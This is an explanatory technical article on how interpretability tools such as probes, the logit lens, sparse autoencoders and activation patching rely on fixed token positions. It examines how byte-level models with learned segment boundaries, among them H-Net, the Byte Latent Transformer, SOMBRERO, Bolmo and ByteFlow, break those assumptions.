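# Interpreting models whose basic units of computation are learned rather than fixed

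## What interpretability tools assume about tokens and layers

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Language models are programs that predict how a text continues, and nearly all of them use a transformer, a network whose stacked layers each update a set of vectors. Engineers choose the training procedure but don't write the rules that the trained network follows, so researchers have built tools to recover those rules from the numbers inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys these tools and finds that researchers developed and tested them mostly on transformers that produce text one token at a time.

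A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, from a vocabulary that developers fix before training. Some newer models have no such vocabulary, compute over whole sentences, or send different parts of a text through different numbers of layers. The usual interpretability tools rely on properties of ordinary models that researchers seldom state, because nearly every model they studied had them. The tools may give incorrect results on models that lack those properties.

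### A grid of activations

Before an ordinary language model runs, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token, and each layer then updates every vector. The vector at one layer and one position is an activation, so a single run fills a grid with one row per token position and one column per layer. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) work mainly on Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token prompt therefore gives 320 layer outputs, or about 1.3 million numbers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents the grid in a browser interface for beginners, with a clickable cell for each layer and position.

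Two components of each layer add something to the activation and leave the rest in place. With $h_\ell$ for the activations after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention (Attn) carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Much of the tooling relies on the fact that each layer only adds, which makes the activations along one row successive states of a single running sum.

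### The standard tools

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations from a chosen place in the grid. It has the form $\hat{y} = g(Wh_\ell + b)$, where training fits $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) damaged prompts by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or by mixing in irrelevant sentences. They then trained a probe to predict from the first layer's output alone whether the model would fail. The probe reached a mean AUC of 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Such a result shows that the activation contains the information, though later layers may not use it.

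The logit lens skips the remaining layers by multiplying an intermediate activation directly by the output matrix, $W_U h_\ell$, and lists the tokens that score highest. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, applying it to the layer-20 activation at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower puts "France" first and "Paris" third. Readings from early layers are often hard to interpret because an intermediate activation may not be in the format that the output matrix handles.

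A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. An encoder $E$ maps the activation to a long list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activation from the list. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h_\ell - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z = E(h_\ell),$$

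averaged over a large corpus. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and try to name it. Standard SAEs take in the state of one token at a time and aim to reconstruct that state, a choice that *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) questions.

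Activation patching is an experiment on the grid, where the other tools only read from it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The model processes a clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") while the researcher stores its activations; it processes a corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in"); and it processes the corrupted prompt again with one stored activation copied in from the clean run. A score $S$, usually the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", gives the recovery fraction:

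$$\frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}{S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose "Paris" leads by 4 in the clean run and trails by 2 in the corrupted run. A patch that gives it a lead of 1 has a recovery fraction of (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or one half. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Researchers usually repeat the patch at every token position and layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this across all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, for 160 pairs of prompts.

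A circuit is the set of model components and connections that produce a given behaviour. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a minimal subgraph of the model's computation that carries out one task, with attention heads, neurons or whole layers as typical nodes. To find a circuit automatically, researchers measure or estimate the effect of patching each connection, combine the effects over a dataset of similar prompts, and keep the connections with the largest effects. The resulting circuit is seldom complete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of behavioural variance.

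### Three shared assumptions

These methods rely, to different degrees, on the same three assumptions about the grid.

Alignment is the assumption that a position plays the same role in every run a researcher compares. Patching copies the activation at layer 20, position 5 of one run into layer 20, position 5 of another, which makes sense only if both positions hold, say, the end of the subject's name. Zhang and Nanda therefore replace words only with similar ones of the same token length, and they use only single-token names in a task about people's names. Circuit discovery that tracks positions needs alignment across the entire dataset. Haklay and colleagues can average position by position over prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" because every prompt in that set has the same number of tokens and each position plays the same role throughout, which is true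 of few natural datasets.

The fixed-list assumption is that the list of positions is set before the model runs. The tokenizer finishes before the first layer starts, and the network cannot add or delete positions while it processes a prompt. Researchers rarely state this assumption because ordinary transformers give them no reason to doubt it, but every recovery fraction depends on it. When a researcher overwrites an activation and the output changes, the researcher can attribute the change to the contents of that activation because the grid of activations has kept its shape.

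Uniform depth is the assumption that every position passes once through the same layers. "Layer 20" then means the same thing at every position, so researchers can train a probe or an SAE on layer-20 activations pooled from all positions, and can treat logit-lens readings from successive layers as a history of the prediction. The assumption fits ordinary models. *ConceptMoE* (2026) notes that they allocate the same amount of computation to every position, however easy the text is.

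Some ordinary models already satisfy this last assumption only in part. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each activation to a few of many small MLPs, called experts, so all positions pass through the same number of layers but not the same weights. Barez and colleagues point out that a patch at one layer may change which experts the router selects in later layers, making it hard to separate the effect of the copied activation from the effect of the new route. A similar but worse problem arises in any model where a patch can change the list of positions.

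A failed assumption affects some tools more than others. Probes and SAEs work on one activation at a time and don't compare runs, so a shift of two positions between prompts doesn't directly affect them. They still need a rule for choosing which activations to collect, such as "the last token of the word". Patching is the most vulnerable because it needs both layers and token positions to match between runs.

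### Where ordinary tokenizers already cause trouble

Token positions in two prompts can easily be misaligned, even in models with a fixed vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as Lincroft and colleagues mention, the word "Colosseum" takes four tokens. Counting "The" as position 1, the name fills positions 2 to 5 and "is" comes at position 6. The words after the name line up with those in "The Eiffel Tower is in" only if "Eiffel Tower" also takes four tokens. If it took three, copying the activation at position 5 from the clean run to the corrupted run would put the activation for "is" at the last token of "Colosseum". The mistake would not be visible in the recovery fraction. Tokenizers also differ between models, so a pair of prompts that lines up in one may not line up in another.

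Patching studies usually discard prompts whose token counts do not match. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which tests how language models handle real and invented drug names, keeps a group of matched prompts for patching only if the names and the full prompts have identical token lengths in all versions. After that filter and another for a measurable effect, 168 groups remain. Garg and Beck damaged prompts in four ways, but in pretrained models they could patch only with replaced and misspelled words, because deleting words or inserting sentences changes the token count. Their account of where in the grid these models recover from damage therefore leaves out word deletion, which was one of the two most destructive kinds of damage in their tests.

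Software can also force a match between token positions that don't correspond. The library in *reward-lens* (2026) works on reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. It patches activations between a preferred and a dispreferred answer, which can differ in length. The code cuts the source activations to the length of the target and copies them position by position over the length they share. Once the wordings diverge, the activation at position 40 of one answer replaces the activation at position 40 of the other, even if the tokens there are unrelated. A large effect from such a patch might come from the component under study or from the mismatched positions.

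One way around the problem is to add random noise to the vectors of the key words, which corrupts the prompt without changing any token and so keeps the tokens aligned. But Zhang and Nanda found that noise and word replacement give different results on the same model. When they tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the peak effect was two to five times as high under noise as under replacement, and noise showed a clear concentration around layer 16 that did not stand out under replacement. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that normal text never produces, and they recommend word replacement, even though it needs prompts of equal length.

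A better approach matches positions by role. Researchers studying factual recall have long patched at the last token of the subject, wherever it appears, and Haklay and colleagues extend the idea to whole prompts with schemas, which label spans of tokens by their function. This approach can still run into trouble because models don't always represent a word equally well at its last token. Busigin and Pinter took words that the tokenizer treats as one token and split them artificially in two, so that the model had to rebuild each word at its last piece. Its success varied. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2-7B continues much as it would after the intact word, but when the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word.

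Across the full pool of 8,933 words, the splits were ranked by how closely the activation at the last piece resembled that of the intact word. The model's most likely next token matched the intact case 78 percent of the time in the top fifth and 24 percent in the bottom fifth. Tokenizers would rarely produce these splits by themselves, so the figures probably overstate the problem in everyday text. Still, they show that two positions with the same label, "end of the word *advanced*", can hold quite different contents.

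Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) observe in *Byte Latent Transformer* that byte-pair encoding, the method behind many tokenizers, can split the same opening words differently depending on what follows them. A researcher who lengthens a prompt and retokenizes it may therefore change some token positions before the added text.

### Three families of model that break the assumptions

Models with ordinary tokenizers use a fixed list of tokens and, for the most part, pass every token through the same number of layers. Three newer families of models depart from this in at least one respect, and little interpretability work has studied them directly. Barez and colleagues' discussion of how far current methods carry over to other designs covers convolutional, state-space, diffusion and mixture-of-experts models, but not learned segments or repeated layers.

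Models with learned byte segments take in raw bytes (one per letter in plain English text), group them into segments of varying length, and run a large main network on one vector, or unit, per segment. In the Byte Latent Transformer, a small separate model determines the boundaries while the data loads. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduced H-Net, in which a boundary module inside the network computes the boundaries from activations.

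H-Net violates the assumption that the list of units is fixed. A patch in the layers before the boundary module could move a boundary, and the main network would then process a different number of units than in the unpatched run. The Byte Latent Transformer fixes its list before the main network starts, much as a tokenizer does, but its boundaries depend on context, so the same word may be segmented differently in two prompts, which makes the prompts harder to align. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (Haltiuk, 2026) describes byte-level models of this kind as producing two distributions, one over the next byte and one over where the boundaries fall. A standard logit lens would show only the next-byte distribution.

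Models with sentence or concept units compute on vectors that each stand for several tokens or a whole sentence. Meta's Large Concept Model predicts one sentence vector after another, while *ConceptMoE* merges predictable tokens into concepts inside the network. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) adds a module that works on chunks of tokens to an otherwise ordinary model.

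The alignment between positions and parts of a sentence fails first. If one unit covers "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", no position holds the subject alone, and a patch replaces the subject, the verb and the city together. Where the network decides which tokens to merge, as in *ConceptMoE*, there is no fixed list of units either. Fine detail may also be harder to recover from such units, since language models that run on the learned spans of *ReconSpan* (2026) recover topics more readily than exact wording. The usual scores also need rethinking, because research on transformers has concentrated "almost exclusively" on single-token outputs, according to *Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025). A main network that outputs a sentence vector has no logit for "Paris" to compare with one for "Rome".

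Variable-depth models change how much computation a position receives. A looped model applies the same block of layers several times, and other designs skip layers or use a halting rule to stop processing a position early.

Looped models can keep an ordinary tokenizer, but they break the assumption that every token passes through the same number of layers. "Layer 20" in a looped model might be the end of the fourth pass through a block of five layers, with the same weights as layers 5, 10 and 15. If the model has a halting rule, the neighbouring position may have stopped before reaching that layer. A sparse autoencoder trained on all activations at "layer 20" would then pool activations from different stages of the computation, or some activations would be missing.

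The word "patch" has two unrelated meanings in this literature. Pagnoni and colleagues call their segments patches and use "patching" for dividing text into them, as in "entropy patching". Activation patching means copying an activation from one run into another. Both meanings can apply in a single experiment, such as one that copies the vector for a byte patch between runs. Hwang and colleagues call these segments chunks, and "segment" is the safer word for both patches and chunks.

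## How a model decides where a segment begins

A byte-level model still has to group bytes, because running a large network on every byte takes too much compute. The component that groups them determines which vectors the main network receives and what text each vector describes, so anyone probing or patching those vectors needs to know what it computes. Small differences in design can affect what a vector describes. In some designs, the vector at the start of a word's segment reflects none of that word's letters.

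### From bytes to units and back

Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, describe a general scheme that fits most of these models.

1. A local encoder reads every byte and produces one vector per byte, which also reflects earlier bytes.
2. A boundary module gives each byte a score and turns the score into a yes or no.
3. The model forms one unit per segment and passes the units to the main network.
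4. An expansion step copies the main network's outputs back to the byte positions.
5. A local decoder predicts the next byte at every position.

Most of the computation happens in the third step. In the 680-million-parameter H-Net of Hwang and colleagues, the encoder and decoder have four layers each and the main network has 22. The encoder and decoder layers are Mamba-2 layers, which carry a running summary from byte to byte and have no attention heads.

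A second route, the skip path, takes the encoder's byte vectors around the main network and straight to the decoder. With $\hat{x}_t$ for the encoder's vector at byte $t$ and $u_t$ for the expanded output of the main network, H-Net's decoder receives

$$z_t = u_t + W\hat{x}_t,$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. Within one segment $u_t$ is the same vector at every byte. Suppose a segment starts at the space before "Tower". The decoder then uses the same main-network output to predict "T", "o", "w", "e" and "r", and only the skip path tells it that "Tow" has already appeared. Spelling can therefore depend heavily on vectors that never enter the main network, and an analyst who studies only the units will miss them.

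Hwang and colleagues start $W$ close to zero so that byte detail enters gradually during training. They also normalise the output of each part, because the main network's many layers would otherwise produce vectors so large that the encoder's would have little effect.

Other models build the skip path differently. Pagnoni and colleagues describe the Byte Latent Transformer's decoder as starting from the encoder's final byte vectors and adding information from the units through attention. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) later describes the same model's decoder as starting from a plain table of byte embeddings. These embeddings carry only the identity of each byte, without the context that the encoder has gathered. An analyst would have to check the code of the particular model to see which version it uses.

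### Byte Latent Transformer: a separate model measures uncertainty

The small model that sets the Byte Latent Transformer's boundaries has 100 million parameters and predicts one byte at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every possible next byte, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is:

$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i}).$$

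The sum runs over all byte values $v$, and $x_{<i}$ stands for the bytes before position $i$. The entropy is 2 bits if four bytes are equally likely and all others are impossible, and close to zero if one byte is nearly certain.

Pagnoni and colleagues tried two rules. The global rule starts a segment at byte $i$ if $H(x_i)$ exceeds a threshold. The relative rule starts one if the entropy has risen by more than a threshold since the previous byte. The table shows both rules applied to part of "a zebra ran". The entropies are invented for illustration, and the space before "zebra" is assumed to have an entropy of 0.5 bits.

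| Byte | z | e | b | r | a | space | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy in bits (invented) | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Change from previous byte | +2.6 | −1.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +2.4 |

With a global threshold of 1.2, segments start at "z", at "e" and at the "r" of "ran", so "zebra" splits into "z" and "ebra" plus the space after it. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 adds a cut before "b". The relative rule with a threshold of 0.4 keeps "zebra" and the space in one segment. A real example from Pagnoni and colleagues resembles the first case. In "George R.R. Martin", the "G" is its own segment and a second segment runs from "e" to the end of the name, because the rest is easy to predict.

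Users can change the threshold after training. Pagnoni and colleagues choose it to give a desired average segment length on the training data. In one comparison, they lowered it from 0.6 to 0.1 when running the trained model, which improved task results but required more main-network steps. Two analysts can therefore study the same weights with different segments, so their results are hard to interpret unless they report the threshold.

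Repetition in the text also moves boundaries. Multiple-choice questions repeat much of their wording, so entropy falls as the text goes on and the segments grow longer. For a large training run, Pagnoni and colleagues countered this by using the relative rule and clearing the small model's context at every line break. An analyst has to reproduce these steps to get the segments the model had in training.

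In this design, the entropy at a byte depends only on the bytes before it. This is convenient for interpretability because adding words to the end of a prompt leaves all earlier boundaries in place. The drawback is that the small model determines the boundaries, so researchers cannot learn the reasons for them by probing the main network.

### H-Net: the network scores its own boundaries

H-Net's boundary module compares the encoder's vectors at neighbouring bytes. It multiplies the current vector by one learned matrix to get a query $q_t$ and the previous vector by another to get a key $k_{t-1}$. The boundary score is

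$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\bigr).$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. H-Net computes the score as ½(1 − cosine) and starts a new segment when the score is at least 0.5, which happens when the cosine is zero or negative. For example, a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.05, so the current segment continues, while a cosine of −0.4 gives 0.7, so a new segment starts. The first byte of a text always gets a score of 1.

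This formula builds in a preference for cutting where the encoder's vectors change direction. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), who present a variant of H-Net in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, state that both matrices start training as identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged. The earliest scores therefore measure how much neighbouring encoder vectors differ. Dauncey and Wattenhofer (2026), in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning*, consider this starting point a hand-made rule in a method meant to learn everything from data. Because of this rule, it would be unsurprising to find that a trained H-Net cuts where its encoder's vectors change direction.

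At each boundary, H-Net passes the encoder's vector for that byte to the main network. It drops the other bytes' vectors from this route without averaging them in. The main network uses wider vectors than the encoder (1,536 numbers compared with 1,024 in the smaller one-stage model), so H-Net attaches the same 512 learned numbers to every unit. A probe on the main network's input can ignore those 512 because they never vary.

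A yes-or-no cut poses a problem for training, which works by making small changes and following their effect on the error. Moving a score from 0.30 to 0.31 doesn't change the cut. H-Net therefore blends each output of the main network with the ones before it. For unit $j$ with boundary score $P_j$ and main-network output $\hat{z}_j$, the smoothed output is

$$\bar{z}_j = P_j\,\hat{z}_j + (1 - P_j)\,\bar{z}_{j-1}.$$

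At a boundary with a score of 0.7, smoothing produces a vector that is 70 percent the unit's own output and 30 percent the previous smoothed output. With a score of 1, there is no blending. When Hwang and colleagues removed the smoothing, the share of bytes that became boundaries swung widely during training and the model predicted text worse. Because of smoothing, the vector that leaves the main network can differ from the one that reaches the decoder, most of all at uncertain boundaries.

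Without further pressure, H-Net could make every byte a boundary or almost none. Hwang and colleagues add a ratio loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\bigl((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\bigr),$$

where $F$ is the fraction of bytes that became boundaries, $G$ is the average score and $N$ is the desired number of bytes per unit. With $N = 6$ and both $F$ and $G$ at one sixth, the loss is 1. If both rise to one half, it is 1.8, and if every byte becomes a boundary with a score of 1, it is 6.

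The ratio loss has a weight of only 0.03 in the total loss, so it moves the rate toward the target but doesn't guarantee that the model reaches it. Hwang and colleagues aimed for 6 bytes per unit and got 4.8 in the smaller one-stage model. Neitemeier and colleagues trained an H-Net with a target of 5 and got 3.95, then reached 4.97 after raising the weight to 1.

### Which bytes a unit has seen

Suppose the one-stage H-Net, which tends to cut at spaces, places boundaries at the two spaces in "a zebra ran". The segment that starts at the first space is " zebra", and its unit is the encoder's vector at that space. The encoder reads from left to right, so this vector reflects "a " and no letter of "zebra". The word reaches the main network one unit later, in the vector at the second space, even though that vector is the unit for " ran".

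A unit in H-Net thus takes in the text up to the first byte of its segment, and its output helps predict what comes next, which here is the letters of "zebra" and the space after them. Similarly, an ordinary language model's activation at one token contains that token and predicts the next one. Naming the unit after the segment that starts there causes confusion. A researcher who wants H-Net's representation of a word should use the unit at the first boundary on or after the word's last byte, because "the unit of the segment *zebra*" is a vector computed before the word appeared.

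The Byte Latent Transformer instead builds each unit with an attention step that gathers information from all the bytes of that segment, so the unit for "ebra" includes information from those four letters and the space after them. The decoder must not use this unit to predict the "b", since the unit already contains it. Kallini and colleagues state the rule that prevents this. At each byte, the decoder uses the unit of the previous segment, except at the last byte of a segment, where it uses that segment's own unit. In the example with the global threshold at 1.2, the decoder uses the unit for "z" to predict "b", "r", "a" and the space. It first uses the unit for "ebra" at the space, to predict the "r" of "ran".

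The Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net mark boundaries one byte apart. When a hard-to-predict "z" follows a space, the Byte Latent Transformer marks the "z", while H-Net marks the space, the last byte available when the prediction has to be made. In both cases the main network runs just before the model predicts "z", so a byte-by-byte comparison would show a disagreement where the models behave alike. Other designs, such as the one in *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026), label the end of a segment instead of its start, so boundary lists need to be shifted before comparison.

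### SOMBRERO: one vector per score

SOMBRERO keeps H-Net's overall structure but simplifies the boundary module. The module scores each byte by taking a weighted sum of the entries in the encoder's vector for that byte, then applying a sigmoid, which maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1: $p_t = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot \hat{x}_t)$. This has the same form as a linear probe. The weights $w$ give the one direction in the encoder's activations that produces boundaries, and an analyst can read it from the model without training anything. H-Net has no such single direction because its score depends on how two vectors relate.

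Hwang and colleagues argued that comparing neighbours helps because meaning shifts at boundaries. Neitemeier and colleagues suggest another reason. In an untrained network whose vectors have many dimensions, most cosines lie near 0 and most scores near 0.5 until the encoder has learned something useful. This delay may keep the model from settling on far too few boundaries early in training. On an artificial task, sigmoid scores with H-Net's smoothing at first produced too few boundaries, while cosine scores did not.

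H-Net smooths the units and then copies them out to the bytes, so the scores of bytes inside a segment don't affect the blend. To fix this, SOMBRERO copies the units first and then smooths one byte at a time, using a confidence $c_t$ that is the larger of $p_t$ and $1 - p_t$. The blend at each byte is $c_t$ times the current unit plus $1 - c_t$ times the blend at the previous byte. Every score therefore affects the output and receives a training signal. The main network's contribution can also vary within a segment, which it doesn't in H-Net.

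Another loss trains SOMBRERO to give higher boundary scores where it predicts the next byte poorly. If the model gave the actual next byte a probability of 0.9, the loss pulls the score towards 0.1. If the probability was 0.05, the loss pulls the score towards 0.95. Any correlation between SOMBRERO's boundaries and surprisal is therefore partly a result of this loss, unlike the weaker correlation in H-Net.

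In models of about one billion parameters, changing the smoothing lowered the prediction error from 0.670 to 0.657 bits per byte, and the final design also reached about 0.657. At 2.19 billion parameters, H-Net and SOMBRERO both had an error of 0.613.

### Bolmo: one byte of lookahead

*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converts Olmo 3 7B, a finished model with an ordinary tokenizer, into one that reads bytes. It keeps the transformer layers as the main network and trains new local parts around them. The boundary module learns to reproduce the old tokenizer's cuts, which is hard for a module that reads only from left to right, because tokenizers take later text into account. For example, the natural cut in "flowerbed" comes after "flower", but a module that has read only that far can't determine whether "bed" or a plural "s" comes next.

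Bolmo uses H-Net's cosine formula but compares the current byte with the next one, and it places a boundary after the current byte if the score passes a threshold. With this one byte of lookahead, it soon matched more than 99 percent of the tokenizer's decisions. The unit is the encoder's vector at the segment's last byte, such as the "r" in "flower", so it covers the whole segment. A module without lookahead can delay its decision until it reads the "b" that starts the next segment, but the unit then covers "flowerb".

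A boundary placed this way leaks information about a byte that the model has not yet predicted. Minixhofer and colleagues put the leak at one bit, since the boundary is either there or not. The raw score could leak far more. Stored as a 16-bit number, it could identify the next byte exactly, and the model could learn during training to use it to pass that byte to the decoder. They therefore don't smooth by score, and they train the boundary module only on the tokenizer's cuts. Ordinary tokenizers leak too. If a text contains the token "Wor", for example, the next letters are probably not "ld". Still, when a probe predicts the next byte from Bolmo's activations on a prompt, some of its accuracy may come from the leaked bit.

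When Bolmo writes text, the next byte does not exist yet, so the decoder places the boundaries instead. It chooses among 512 symbols, two for each byte value, one for the byte alone and one for the byte followed by a boundary. Bolmo therefore uses a shallow module to segment the prompt and the full depth of the network to segment its output. The same sentence could have different segments depending on whether the model read it or wrote it.

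One byte of lookahead isn't always enough to place a boundary correctly. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a vowel sign that belongs to the preceding letter and a letter that starts a new written character can begin with the same byte in UTF-8, the standard encoding (Kim 2026, *The Right Byte First*). If the preceding text is also identical, a module that sees only that next byte must make the same decision in both cases, however well it is trained. Kim trained small boundary predictors on 17 languages with such scripts. With one symbol of lookahead, their error rate on written-character boundaries was 8.76 percent under UTF-8 and 0.06 percent under an encoding that puts the more informative byte first.

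Bolmo stays close to its parent, Olmo 3, in other ways. Each byte's embedding includes the embedding of the longest token from the old vocabulary that ends at that byte. Kim examined a released model converted from Qwen3-8B with Minixhofer and colleagues' method, and found that it kept at least 97 percent of the old tokenizer's cuts in each of 18 languages. Bolmo's main network also remains compatible with Olmo 3. Minixhofer and colleagues took the weight changes that had taught Olmo 3 to follow instructions and added them to Bolmo without further training. This raised Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for the adapted Olmo 3. Probes trained on Olmo 3 might therefore work on Bolmo's main network, though this experiment did not test them.

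### ByteFlow: a fixed number of units

ByteFlow Net, which Deng, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) present in *ByteFlow*, has no learned boundary module. It applies a formula from information theory, the coding rate, to the encoder's vectors:

$$R(h_{1:t}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\Bigl(I + \tfrac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\,h_{1:t}h_{1:t}^{\top}\Bigr).$$

Here $h_{1:t}$ holds the vectors of the first $t$ bytes, $d$ is their dimension and $\varepsilon^2$ sets the sensitivity. The rate is high when the vectors point in many different directions. A byte's score is how much its vector raises the rate, $R(h_{1:t}) - R(h_{1:t-1})$. For example, with unit vectors and $d/\varepsilon^2 = 10$, the first vector contributes ½ ln 11, or 1.20. A second vector at right angles to it adds another 1.20, while an exact copy adds only ½ ln(21/11), or 0.32.

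ByteFlow Net then keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring bytes, with no threshold. In the main experiments it reduces 8,192 bytes to 3,200 units, about one for every 2.6 bytes. Every text of a given length therefore has the same number of units, which simplifies computation. But during training, whether a byte is kept depends on the scores of all the other bytes, including later ones, so two texts with the same opening may have different units there. Deng and colleagues point out that the network cannot read the content of later bytes when it makes a prediction. The choice of units still depends on those bytes, so it can leak a little information about them, as Bolmo's boundaries do.

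Deng and colleagues tested several rules for choosing where segments begin, all in their own architecture at 600 million parameters. The coding rate gave 0.86 bits per byte, entropy 0.91, cosine similarity 0.92 and random cuts 1.04. The cosine version used neither H-Net's learned matrices nor its threshold, and the entropy version did not use a separate model, so the test compares scoring formulas and is weaker evidence of how the original models would rank.

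### Boundaries learned by trial and reward

Dauncey and Wattenhofer use reinforcement learning instead of smoothing. They treat each boundary as a decision, and training makes decisions more likely when good results follow. The model computes a sigmoid score at each byte and, during training, places a boundary there with that probability.

The reward compares two predictions of each later byte, one from the full model and one from the encoder's vectors alone. If the encoder alone gives the correct byte a probability of 0.2 and the full model gives it 0.4, the reward is ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. Each decision is credited with the rewards for the bytes that follow, multiplied by 0.99 for each byte of distance, so a reward 50 bytes later counts for about 60 percent. Subtracting the average over the training batch shows whether a decision led to better results than usual at that position. A separate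 loss keeps the rate near one boundary per five bytes.

In the main version, a score also depends on whether any of the previous seven bytes was a boundary, so moving one boundary can directly change the next ones even if the encoder's vectors stay the same. A simpler version without this dependence performed about as well and would be easier to analyze.

With 147 million parameters, the main version reached 1.297 bits per byte, compared with 1.386 for H-Net's method and 1.299 for cuts copied from a tokenizer. These models are small, and Dauncey and Wattenhofer note that the advantages of such architectures have appeared only with far more computation. Each of these papers reports that its own method did best in its tests, so it remains unclear which rule is best.

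### What an analyst can read directly

All these models provide a number for every byte and a list of boundaries, which can be read without a probe. The table shows what the number is in each model and whether text after the marked position can affect the boundary.

| Model | Score at each byte | Rule | What the unit covers | Can later text change a boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte Latent Transformer | Entropy from a separate model | Above a threshold, or a sharp rise | Its whole segment | No |
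| H-Net | Cosine with the previous byte | At least 0.5 | Text up to the segment's first byte | No |
| SOMBRERO | Sigmoid of one vector | Above a threshold | Text up to the marked byte | No |
| Bolmo, reading a prompt | Cosine with the next byte | Above a threshold | Its whole segment | Yes, the next byte |
| ByteFlow Net, in training | Gain in coding rate | Highest scores in the text | Text up to the selected byte | Yes, any later byte |
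| Dauncey and Wattenhofer, in training | Sigmoid | Random draw | Text up to the marked byte | No |

The scores carry more information than the boundaries. H-Net places a boundary whether the score is 0.51 or 0.99, but after smoothing, the output for a unit that scored 0.51 is almost half earlier material. In a two-stage H-Net, the main network is itself an H-Net that groups the first stage's units into larger ones. This gives two sets of scores, the second of which covers only the bytes that the first stage kept. Bolmo's decoder also gives a score as it writes, which is the probability that a segment ends after the next byte. This is the sum of the probabilities of the 256 symbols that include a boundary.

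Boundaries also change during training. In Dauncey and Wattenhofer's runs, the boundaries settled after about a tenth of training. Dang and colleagues raise the target from 5 to 6.5 bytes per unit, so an early and a late version of the same model may divide the same sentence differently.

Researchers usually summarize segment length as the average number of bytes per unit, which Dang and colleagues call bytes per innermost chunk. For example, a 24-byte text split into five segments averages 4.8. The smaller one-stage H-Net also averages 4.8 on English, while the GPT-2 tokenizer averages 4.6. Comparing these averages across languages requires care because some characters take more than one byte. Hwang and colleagues' two-stage model for Chinese averages 5.8 bytes per unit, but a Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a typical unit spans about two characters.

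## What learned boundaries follow

H-Net learns to divide text into segments without being given word boundaries. Training sets a target for the number of segments, but otherwise the boundaries can fall wherever they help the model predict the next byte. Many fall in places that people recognise, such as the spaces between words. It is harder to establish how closely the boundaries match these places, and whether a closer match makes a better model.

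### Boundaries drawn on text

Hwang and colleagues show where two trained H-Nets cut one English passage. The one-stage model cuts mostly at spaces and similar characters. In the two-stage model, the first stage cuts at spaces and also within the first few letters of each word, after which the rest of the word is usually easy to predict. The second stage removes many of these cuts and leaves larger groups, including "the backbone", "such as" and "(ii)".

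H-Net still often cut between words when the spaces were removed from the passage. This is the most informative of the displays because it rules out the simplest explanation of the others, that the model had only learned to react to the space character.

Hwang and colleagues count interpretability among H-Net's advantages based on these pictures, which seems too generous. They give no number for "often". They also chose the passage, and a reader who notices "the backbone" may well overlook a group that ends in the middle of a word. Nor can the pictures show whether the learned cuts are better than a fixed rule. Hwang and colleagues tested that separately with an H-Net that always cuts at spacelike characters, and the results suggest that on English, one stage of learning roughly rediscovered this rule. At the smaller of two sizes, the fixed rule and the learned one-stage boundaries both gave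 0.755 bits per byte. At the larger size, the fixed rule was slightly ahead, 0.726 to 0.728.

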